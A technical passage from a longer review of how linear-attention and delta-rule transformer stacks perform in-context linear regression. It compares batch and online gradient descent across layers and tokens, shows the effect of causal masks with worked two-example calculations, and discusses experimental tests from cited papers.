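How easily each method can add a new example depends on what it carries forward. The delta-rule layer updates its state once more and can then discard the example. In the stack, a new example changes w_1, which changes every residual after the first layer, so all the later layers must be recomputed. The stack must also adjust its step size to the number of examples, because with a fixed β, adding examples raises the eigenvalues of XXᵀ until a batch step overshoots. The stability condition for one online step, 0 < β‖x_t‖² < 2, doesn't depend on the number of examples.

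### A stack of delta-rule layers

Suppose each layer of a stack uses the delta rule, starts from an empty state and receives the errors that the layers below have left. Let W be the sum of the final states of those lower layers, so that the label of example t is now y_t − W·x_t. Within the new layer, the state s_t follows

s_t = s_(t−1) + β(y_t − W·x_t − s_(t−1)·x_t) x_t,  with s_0 = 0.

Adding W to both sides and writing u_t = W + s_t gives

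u_t = u_(t−1) + β(y_t − u_(t−1)·x_t) x_t,  with u_0 = W.

This is the delta rule on the original labels, starting from W. An empty state with changed labels is equivalent to the old state with the original labels, for the same reason as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. A stack of L delta-rule layers therefore makes L passes over the prompt and takes Ln online steps. Each pass multiplies the error by

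M = (I − βx_n x_nᵀ) ⋯ (I − βx_1 x_1ᵀ),

so the error after L layers is Mᴸ(−w⋆).

On the two-example prompt, the first layer ends at (1.25, 0.75) and leaves errors of −0.25 and 0. The second layer starts at zero and moves to (−0.125, 0) after the first example, then to (−0.0625, 0.0625) after the second. The sum of the two layers' final values is (1.1875, 0.8125).

| Layers | Prediction with linear attention | Prediction with the delta rule |
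|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.188 |
| 3 | 3.125 | 3.141 |

On this prompt, the delta rule has a clear advantage in the first layer, but the later layers of the two stacks make progress at similar rates. After the first pass, each delta-rule layer multiplies the error by 0.75, while each linear-attention layer multiplies the slowest component of its error by 0.81.

The derivation requires every example to read a layer's final state before passing its error to the next layer. An ordinary DeltaNet is causal, so each example reads the state at its own position instead, and the layers no longer correspond exactly to successive passes over the data. Passing on the errors is also necessary because if every layer started with the original labels and an empty state, all the layers would compute the same model and adding more would not improve it.

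Both kinds of stack are special cases of one whose layers compute gradients in chunks of b tokens, as in the test-time-training layers of Sun and colleagues, and pass their errors to the next layer as above. With L layers, such a stack takes Ln/b gradient steps. Setting b = n gives the linear-attention stack, and b = 1 gives the stack of delta-rule layers. Depth and sequence position therefore both add steps to the same computation, though the steps have different gradients.

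### Batch steps written out as tokens

A step at each token doesn't have to be an online step. Huang and colleagues study a one-layer model that must output w⋆ instead of a prediction for a query. The model can first write intermediate estimates, each as a new token at the end of the prompt. They treat this as a simple version of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate results before its answer.

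The example tokens are (x_i, y_i, 0, 0), and the last token is (0, 0, w, 1), where w is the current estimate. It starts at zero. The attention weights give example i the score

x_i·w − y_i,

which is the error of w on that example. The 1 in the last token is there to bring in the label. The value of example i is −ηx_i, written into the coordinates for w. After division by n and the residual connection, the new estimate is

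w − (η/n) Σ_i (x_i·w − y_i) x_i.

This is the same batch step as in a linear-attention stack with A = ηI. The model then appends the result to the sequence and applies the same layer again. On the two-example prompt with η = 1, it would write (1.5, 1), then (1, 0.75), then (1.125, 0.875), the same linear models as in the first three layers of the stack.

Layer steps store their progress by changing the labels, and no token contains the weight vector. Token steps run as a loop along the sequence, leaving the labels fixed and writing each new estimate of the weight vector into a token. The model could delete older estimates without affecting the next one, because their input and label coordinates contribute nothing to the scores.

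Without intermediate tokens, the best one-layer model takes one gradient step with η = n/(n + d + 1), the same step as in the query version of the task. With k intermediate tokens, it can take k + 1 steps. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds weights close to this construction when n is of order d up to logarithmic factors, k is of order log d and η is between 0.1 and 0.9. They train the matrices on both sides of the attention operation, whereas Gatmiry and colleagues trained only one. However, they initialize the irrelevant blocks to zero, give the relevant matrices common eigenvectors and fix one weight.

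The training task also provides much more help than the usual one. The model is given the true gradient descent iterates and trained to predict the next one, with w⋆ as the target after the last. A stack trained only on its final prediction gets no such information about the intermediate steps. This makes it less surprising that the model learns gradient descent, and its success is only weak evidence that a stack trained without the iterates would do the same.

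At test time, the model continues from its own estimates, so small errors could accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that these errors stay bounded, even with more steps than in training or a different covariance. All eigenvalues of a new covariance must lie safely between 0 and 2/η, which is again the step-size condition of gradient descent.

In the experiment, with d = 10, n = 20 and η = 0.4, all weights started at random values. After training, the blocks used in the construction matched it up to a rescaling, and almost all other entries were close to zero. The loss was close to zero with 10 intermediate steps and lower still with 40. The best possible loss without intermediate steps is d(d + 1)/(2(n + d + 1)), or about 1.77, compared with 5 for an estimate of zero.

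### A regression memory that runs through the layers

Conversely, steps from layer to layer can be online steps. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gives every token of a language model its own regression memory, a matrix M that the token carries through the layers. After each layer, the model computes a key k from the token's current contents and updates M so that Mk is close to the layer's output. The next layer can then read from M with a query.

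The examples in this regression are the outputs of earlier layers for the same token. Each layer adds a new example, whereas every layer in the linear-attention stack processes the same n prompt examples. The memory is therefore not a way to find w⋆, even though it is updated from layer to layer.

The update is recursive least squares. Running it along a prompt is slow because it is hard to parallelize, but a transformer already has to compute its layers one after another.

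The choice of update rule made little difference in an experiment with 400-million-parameter models. Replacing recursive least squares with the delta rule increased perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text, where lower is better) by 0.06, and using a plain sum of outer products increased it by 0.07. A standard transformer without the memory across layers was 0.78 worse, so most of the benefit came from having that memory.

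### Tests on a trained model

The readings make different predictions about a trained model, but some obvious tests are less informative than they appear.

| Test | Batch steps across layers | Online steps across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the examples | Same prediction | Different prediction |
| Read a prediction after each layer | Follows w_1, w_2, w_3 and so on | One layer already contains n steps |
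| Add loops | Further batch steps | Further passes over the prompt |
| Repeat the whole prompt | No change if the layer averages over examples | A second pass |

Shuffling the in-context examples does not change the prediction of a full-mask stack without position information, whatever its weights. An unchanged prediction is therefore no evidence of gradient descent, because an untrained stack also passes this test. The test is more useful for a recurrent or causal model, where a change in the prediction rules out a pure batch method.

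*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) tested how the order of examples affects learning in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA. It compared the model learning from eight news-classification examples in its prompt with the same model trained on such examples by three gradient-based optimisers. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than any of the optimisers, whose sensitivity decreased as training continued. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) cites this work as showing that in-context learning can't be full-batch gradient descent, which ignores order.

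This result is evidence against simple batch gradient descent in LLaMA, but it has little bearing on linear-attention stacks because LLaMA has softmax attention, a causal mask and position information. The optimisers also changed the language model's own weights, while the gradient steps in a regression stack change a small linear model implied by the tokens. Sensitivity to order doesn't establish online gradient descent either, since many other computations depend on order.

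An order test should also keep the set of examples fixed. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of order from the effect of example choice by permuting one set of examples in the first measurement and changing the set under a standard order in the second. The same design would suit regression. For the delta rule, the order effect should shrink as β² when β is small, and it should also shrink with repeated passes over a noiseless prompt, because all orders approach w⋆.

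A related test is whether a model fits recent examples better than earlier ones, as the delta rule does on the two-example prompt. Fu and colleagues found this in 2023 in an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, that they trained on the same regression task as their transformer. They concluded that the LSTM behaved more like online gradient descent than the transformer did. Overall error alone would not have distinguished the LSTM's algorithm from five Newton iterations, which had similar error but fit early and recent examples equally well.

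On the two-example prompt, the predictions read after each layer form the two different series shown above, one for the linear-attention stack and one for the delta-rule stack. Both stacks get more accurate overall with depth, so a test to distinguish them has to compare the intermediate values themselves, not just check for improvement from layer to layer.

Fu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their GPT-2 model, and Lutz and colleagues ran a stricter one on their matrix-completion stacks. Von Oswald and colleagues did not test their five untied layers this way.

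For a single layer, the loss alone can rule out a batch gradient step. No single batch step from zero, with or without a preconditioner stored in the weights, can achieve a lower average loss than the optimum described earlier, so a one-layer model that does must be computing something else. Tian and colleagues used this test to distinguish their trained layer, which matched one gradient step in both loss and weights, from the more accurate DeltaNet layers.

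The looped stacks of Gatmiry and colleagues kept improving with extra loops. A looped stack of delta-rule layers would improve too, so this test supports an iterative method but doesn't show whether its steps are batch or online. Adding loops while also comparing different orders of the in-context examples could distinguish the two.

Suppose the prompt contains both examples twice, in the order x_1, x_2, x_1, x_2. A stack that divides its sums by the number of examples computes the same averages as before, so its predictions don't change at any depth. A delta-rule layer makes a second pass over the examples and predicts 3.188 instead of 3.25.

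The result depends on how the stack normalises its sums. If β stays at 0.5 when the number of examples doubles, the first layer predicts 8 instead of 4, and one component of the error then grows by a factor of 1.62 per layer. The test should therefore use a model that either divides by n explicitly or was trained on prompts of different lengths.

Apparently nobody has run this test on a trained regression stack. The nearest experiment is by Song and Chen, whose language models mix neighbouring tokens, making consecutive key-value pairs more similar. When they changed a single token's contribution, they found cases in which it helped successive updates reduce the error on the same earlier pair. Repeated online steps would do the same, but these pairs were only similar, and the layers also lose part of their state between updates. In regression, using exact copies of an example would remove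 both complications.

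## What a causal mask does to gradient descent across layers

A causal mask does not change the prediction of a single linear-attention layer. The query comes last in the prompt, so it attends to every example, and each example still has its original label. The layer therefore applies the usual batch gradient step to the query's prediction.

The difference appears in the second layer. In the first layer, example j updated its label using only examples 1 to j, so its label slot now holds the residual of a model fitted to those examples. The query sums these residuals, but the gradient at its current model requires every residual to come from that model. The sum is therefore no longer that gradient, and the stack stops taking batch gradient descent steps.

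### The two-example prompt under a causal mask

The prompt is the same as before, with x_1 = (1, 0), y_1 = 1, x_2 = (1, 1), y_2 = 2, x_q = (2, 1) and β = 0.5. In the first layer, the first example attends only to itself under the causal mask, so its slot becomes 1 − 0.5·1·1 = 0.5 rather than the −0.5 it would become under a full mask. The second example attends to both examples under either mask, so its slot becomes −0.5 in both cases.

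| Layers passed | Slot of x_1 | Slot of x_2 | Model for the query | Prediction | Prediction with a full mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | (1.5, 0.75) | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.125 | (1.5, 0.625) | 3.625 | 3.125 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 3 |

The causal stack converges to the wrong model, with weights (1.5, 0.5) that fit the second example exactly but miss the first by 0.5. This error does not appear in the label slots, which both go to zero. The slot of x_1 goes to zero because it holds the residual of a separate model, fitted to x_1 alone, whose weights tend to (1, 0) and fit x_1 perfectly.

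With a causal mask, the stopping rule of Gatmiry and colleagues also no longer holds. The rule bounds the query's error by the length of the residual vector times a factor that is √2 for this prompt. After three causal layers, the bound would be 0.25, but the actual error is 0.625.

### The limit of a deep causal stack

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out where such a stack ends up. Let X be the matrix with the example inputs as columns, y the vector of labels and r the vector of label slots. Let T be the lower triangle of the n × n matrix XᵀX, including its diagonal. The entry of T in row j and column i is x_i·x_j if i ≤ j, and zero otherwise. A causal layer then changes the slots by

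r ← (I − βT) r,

whereas a full mask would put XᵀX in place of T. Each layer also adds βXr to the query's model, so after L layers the model is

w_L = βX[I + (I − βT) + … + (I − βT)ᴸ⁻¹] y = X[I − (I − βT)ᴸ] T⁻¹y.

If the powers of I − βT go to zero, the model tends to XT⁻¹y. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which here are the squared lengths of the inputs. The powers therefore vanish exactly when 0 < β‖x_i‖² < 2 for every example. For the prompt,

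T = [1, 0; 1, 2],  T⁻¹y = (1, 0.5),

and the limit is 1·(1, 0) + 0.5·(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), as in the table.

The vector a = T⁻¹y holds one coefficient per example, and row t of the equation Ta = y determines a_t from the coefficients before it. Writing w_(t−1) for the sum of a_i x_i over the earlier examples, row t says that w_(t−1)·x_t + a_t‖x_t‖² = y_t. Solving for a_t gives

w_t = w_(t−1) + (1/‖x_t‖²)(y_t − w_(t−1)·x_t) x_t.

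An infinitely deep causal stack of linear-attention layers computes what a single delta-rule layer computes in one pass with step size 1/‖x_t‖² at example t. Ding and colleagues prove the same identity and describe the infinite-depth limit as online gradient descent with a step size that does not decay.

Adding layers can't correct the answer, because the causal mask keeps x_1 from receiving anything from x_2 at any layer. Least squares on the prompt gives (1, 1), which is 0·x_1 + 1·x_2, so the coefficient of x_1 has to fall from 1 to 0 once the second example is known. Under the mask, it stays at the value that fits the first example alone. When the inputs are orthogonal, T equals XᵀX, no coefficient needs revising, and both masks give the same result at every layer.

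The order of the examples now matters too. If (1, 1) comes first, the predictions are 4, 3.5 and 3.25, and they converge to the correct value of 3 by the same coincidence as with the delta rule.

### Convergence in theory and at practical depth

The causal condition on β is the stability condition for a single online step, applied to every example. It is looser than the condition for a full mask, because the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is at least as large as any ‖x_i‖². On the two-example prompt, β must be below 0.76 with a full mask and below 1 with a causal mask.

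The extra freedom helps little in a stack of ordinary depth, because the powers of a triangular matrix can grow very large before they shrink. Suppose a prompt contains ten copies of an input of length one, each with label 1, and the query is the same input. Setting β = 1 easily satisfies the condition, and the stack reaches the correct prediction of 1 after exactly ten layers, but its predictions after the first five layers are 10, −35, 85, −125 and 127. A smaller β avoids these swings. A full-mask stack needs β < 0.2 on this prompt, and a causal stack of moderate depth should keep β in the same range.

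One possible remedy is to divide by the number of visible examples, so that position j uses η/j instead of η/n. Ding and colleagues analysed this variant and found that its limit is also an online method, but one that multiplies the current model by j/(j + 1) before learning from example j + 1. On the two-example prompt it gives (1.25, 0.75), slightly better than (1.5, 0.5). On longer prompts it does worse than the original version, because it keeps shrinking a model that may already be correct. In their calculations, its error fell more slowly as the number of examples grew.

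### How wrong the limit is

With noiseless labels and inputs that have no preferred direction, the average squared error is (1 − 1/d)ⁿ per dimension, the same as for the delta rule with the same step sizes. For Gaussian inputs, this is lower than the error of the best single linear-attention layer, so depth still helps under a causal mask, but the benefit is limited.

Ding and colleagues tested their theory with constructed weights. They used 40 examples in 16 dimensions, with input coordinates uniform between −1 and 1 and w⋆ drawn from a Gaussian with covariance I. They averaged over 64 prompts, each with 200 separate queries. Under a full mask, the errors on examples and queries fell together from layer to layer. Under a causal mask, the error on the examples also kept falling, but the error on the queries leveled off above 0.1.

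For this distribution, the formula gives an average query error of (16/3)(15/16)ⁿ, which is 0.40 for 40 examples. The error drops below 0.01 at about 98 examples, close to the reported "more than 100".

They also argue that the causal limit may never reach the optimal solution, however many examples the prompt contains, because online gradient descent with a constant step size does not converge. This argument holds only if the labels are noisy. Without noise, w⋆ fits every example, so an update at w⋆ changes nothing, and the error keeps falling towards zero, as their calculation shows. With noise of variance σ² and Gaussian inputs of covariance I, the error per dimension levels off at σ²/(d − 2), because every update fits the noise in its own label exactly.

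Even without noise, the causal limit's error falls more slowly with the number of examples when the inputs have a nonzero mean. Ding and colleagues added 1, 2 or 3 to every input coordinate and found that larger shifts slowed the fall more. With a shift of 3, all the inputs point in nearly the same direction. Once the model is right along that direction, each example removes less than 1 per cent of the remaining squared error, compared with about 6 per cent for unshifted inputs.

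### Changing the query instead of the labels

All of this follows from one set of weights, in which examples pass on residuals. The original inputs and labels don't depend on the mask, and the query can attend to all of them in every layer. A causal stack can therefore take exact batch gradient descent steps if its layers leave the examples unchanged and update the query's input instead.

Let the query hold a working copy x̃ of its input, starting at x_q, and a prediction p, starting at zero. Each layer computes the scores x_i·x̃ and uses them twice:

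p ← p + β Σ_i y_i (x_i·x̃),

x̃ ← x̃ − β Σ_i x_i (x_i·x̃).

After ℓ layers, x̃ equals (I − βXXᵀ)^ℓ x_q. Ordinary gradient descent applies the same matrix to the sum Σ_i y_i x_i. Because the matrix is symmetric, the dot product of x_q and this sum is the same whichever vector the matrix multiplies, so p is exactly the prediction after ℓ batch steps. On the two-example prompt, x̃ goes from (2, 1) to (−0.5, −0.5) to (0.25, 0), and p goes from 4 to 2.75 to 3.125, the same as under a full mask.

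This is the EAGLE rule of Lutz and colleagues with γ = 0, which keeps the example inputs and labels fixed. Each example can run the same computation on its own prefix without disturbing the query if it stores the results in separate coordinates. Each token then needs 2d + 2 numbers instead of d + 1. The narrower format (x_i, y_i) has no room for a working copy, and a layer that changed the query's input would also change the inputs the query has to read.

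von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, proposed a construction of this kind for causal stacks, after noting that simply repeating the one-layer construction gives a biased and probably slower algorithm. Their layers first work only on the query's input and bring it close to (XXᵀ + (1/λ)I)⁻¹x_q, where 1/λ is the strength of a ridge penalty. A single gradient step in a final layer then gives the ridge regression prediction. In the worked example without a penalty, the transformed input is (1, 0). Its dot product with Σ_i y_i x_i = (3, 2) is 3, the correct answer.

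Chebyshev iteration approximates the inverse, with a step size and a momentum term in each layer. Like the untied stacks with Chebyshev step sizes described earlier, it needs order √κ layers, compared with order log κ for GD++. GD++ is faster because it transforms the examples with the covariance of the whole prompt, which is not available at the early examples under a causal mask. A causal mask may therefore still require some extra depth, even though it doesn't prevent a stack from reaching the right answer.

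### Do trained causal models stop at the limit?

The GPT-2-type transformer of Garg and colleagues had a causal mask, but its errors were much lower than this limit would give. In 20 dimensions, the causal limit would leave a normalised error of 0.36 after 20 examples and 0.13 after 40. The trained model's errors, given earlier, were 0.02 and 0.0006.

Ding and colleagues trained softmax transformers with each mask, so their results show how much a causal mask increases error when the algorithm is learned. Each network had 24 layers, either looped or untied, and they trained it on 64,000 prompts of 40 examples each, drawn from the same distribution as above. In some runs, they added a penalty that pushed the outputs at the example positions towards zero, the value they would approach in the constructed stack. The table gives the squared error on new queries.

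| Network | Full mask over the examples | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, with penalty | 0.0086 | 0.19 |
| Looped, no penalty | 0.0067 | 0.050 |
| Untied, with penalty | 0.0076 | 0.044 |
| Untied, no penalty | 0.0025 | 0.016 |

The causal networks had higher error in every row, by a factor of 6 to 22. But all of them had errors below the 0.40 that the constructed stack would reach at infinite depth, and the best had an error 25 times lower than that. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the difference, but training evidently finds something better than the algorithm the theory is based on.

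Of the causal networks, the looped one with the penalty was closest to the limit, with an error of 0.19. Removing the penalty cut its error by almost three quarters, but cut the looped full-mask network's error by less than a quarter. That difference would make sense if the penalty held the causal network to the constructed algorithm, in which vanishing residuals at the examples don't improve the prediction for the query. But the untied networks weaken that explanation, because removing the penalty helped them about equally under both masks.

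Shuffling the examples during training made the causal networks more accurate, but they still generally did worse than those with a full mask. The full mask also did better on nonlinear regression and classification, and in language models of three sizes that Ding and colleagues pretrained with each mask. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with five examples per prompt, the largest model scored 39.5 per cent with a full mask over the prompt and 30.5 per cent with a causal mask. This gap could have many causes, some unrelated to gradient descent on the examples. For instance, a full mask also lets the model read each question and its instructions in both directions.

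### Stacks trained to predict sequences

For linear attention, the best evidence about trained causal stacks comes from next-vector prediction, a task that requires the mask. Von Oswald and colleagues generated sequences of vectors s_1, s_2, and so on, in which each vector is the previous one multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix, plus noise. The matrix is hidden from the network and differs between sequences, and the network has to predict the next vector at each position. Each pair of consecutive vectors is an example, so every position has its own regression problem, with the pairs in its prefix as the data. One causal layer can take a batch gradient descent step on all of these problems at once.

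The network first received tokens that already contained the current and previous vectors, along with empty coordinates for the prediction. A single trained layer then matched one gradient step almost exactly when the step size and initial guess were also fitted.

The six-layer stack was harder to interpret. Its weights had a simple block structure that the authors could reproduce with 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200. Averaging these simplified weights with the trained ones hardly changed the loss. But the authors could not map the simplified algorithm exactly onto their construction with transformed inputs.

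Two indirect comparisons support a similar mechanism. Six steps of their construction, with settings tuned for accuracy rather than for resemblance to the trained stack, had almost the same error as that stack at every sequence length. They also trained linear probes, simple regressions that estimate a given quantity from a layer's tokens. Both the next vector and the transformed input (XXᵀ + (1/λ)I)⁻¹x_q became easier to recover with depth. The second probe is more informative because any accurate network must come closer to the next vector, while a stack that only passed on residuals would not need to compute the transformed input.

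von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the trained stack reduces the error and improves the conditioning at the same time. The evidence fits that description well, but since the probes show only that the information is present, the exact update of each layer remains unknown.

Shuffling the examples could help show how a causal linear-attention stack makes its predictions, provided the stack was trained on regression with joint tokens and has enough room for a working copy of the input. Shuffling will change the prediction from the second layer onwards if the examples pass on residuals, but will have no effect if the stack transforms only the query. Neither paper reports this test on a trained linear stack. Ding and colleagues used constructed weights for linear attention, and shuffling the examples in a sequence would destroy the sequence.

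### From vectors to training pairs

von Oswald and colleagues then trained standard transformers with softmax attention and feedforward blocks on sequences with one vector per token. The first layer learned to attend to the current and the previous token, which produced the joint tokens that the theory assumes. For inputs of high enough dimension, replacing any one of the later softmax layers with a linear-attention layer trained to imitate it barely changed the loss. Replacing the first layer did much more damage, since copying a single token relies on the softmax.

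The same copying causes errors when such a network receives an ordinary regression prompt x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, and so on. The network pairs every token with the next one, so with n examples it learns from n − 1 false pairs (y_i, x_(i+1)) as well as the correct pairs (x_i, y_i). A causal model can therefore solve the wrong regression problem, even if its later layers solve it well. The error first rose with the number of examples and then fell, as it did for least squares on the same mixture of pairs. Training a separator token to go between the pairs, with the network's weights fixed, reduced the error considerably.

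### What one causal layer learns

Theory about training on such sequences covers only a single layer, where the problem of passing on residuals can't arise. The causal mask still has another effect there, because the same weights have to work for prefixes of every length.

Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, studied noiseless sequences whose hidden matrices are diagonal, with complex entries of absolute value one. With joint tokens and the trainable weight blocks restricted to multiples of the identity, one gradient step from zero gives the lowest loss. If the longest sequence has N tokens, the best step size per example approaches 3/(2N) for large N. For a long prefix of t tokens alone, the best step size would be about 1/t. This step, shared by all prefixes, is therefore 50 per cent too large at the end of the longest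 sequence and far too small near the beginning. Dividing by the prefix length would correct this in one layer, but in a deep stack it leads to the slower variant described above.

Joint tokens are essential to that result. When each token holds only the current vector, Sander and colleagues find a zero-loss solution that does not use gradient descent. For these matrices, multiplying each coordinate of a vector by the complex conjugate of the same coordinate in the previous vector gives the hidden entry directly. Attention can form these products if it has at least d heads and learns which positions to compare. The solution depends on noiseless data and on entries of absolute value one, which make division unnecessary.

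*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on the distribution of the first token, training a one-layer linear transformer on sequences converges to one step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem. ("Mesa-optimization" means that a trained network runs an optimisation algorithm of its own.) The paper also proves that this step recovers the true distribution of the sequences if and only if a stronger condition holds. Training may therefore converge to a gradient descent step that does not solve the task.

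### A mask that hides only the query

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, also uses linear attention, but with a non-causal mask that only stops the query from contributing keys and values, as in the full-mask stacks of the earlier sections. The paper shows another way training can depart from gradient steps.

The task is to fit a straight line, with an intercept, to 50 noisy points. The network has two layers, each with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. In Hagiwara's construction, the first layer subtracts the average input and the average label from every token. The second layer computes the variance V of the inputs and their covariance C with the labels, and arranges the entries so that the normalisation divides by V. The result approximates the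 least-squares slope C/V, with an error that the choice of weights can make as small as desired. As explained earlier, a stack of only linear attention layers can't perform this division.

Hagiwara trained ten such networks to output the least-squares prediction, and checked how closely the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second layer followed 1/V. The correlation was above 0.9 in two runs and between 0.22 and 0.82 in the other eight. In the run he analysed in detail, the two-layer network was about as accurate as four tuned gradient steps on the slope. Its average squared error was 0.000058, compared with 0.000061 for four steps and 0.043 for one. Division by normalisation is a plausible explanation for this run's accuracy. Most of the other runs were also accurate despite their lower correlations, so training seems to find several solutions.

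Under a causal mask, this construction would have the same problem as gradient descent with residuals. It would subtract from each example the average of that example's prefix instead of the average of the whole prompt, so the second layer would compute slightly wrong values of V and C. The error should be smaller, however, because prefix averages stabilize after a few examples, so only the early examples would be far off.
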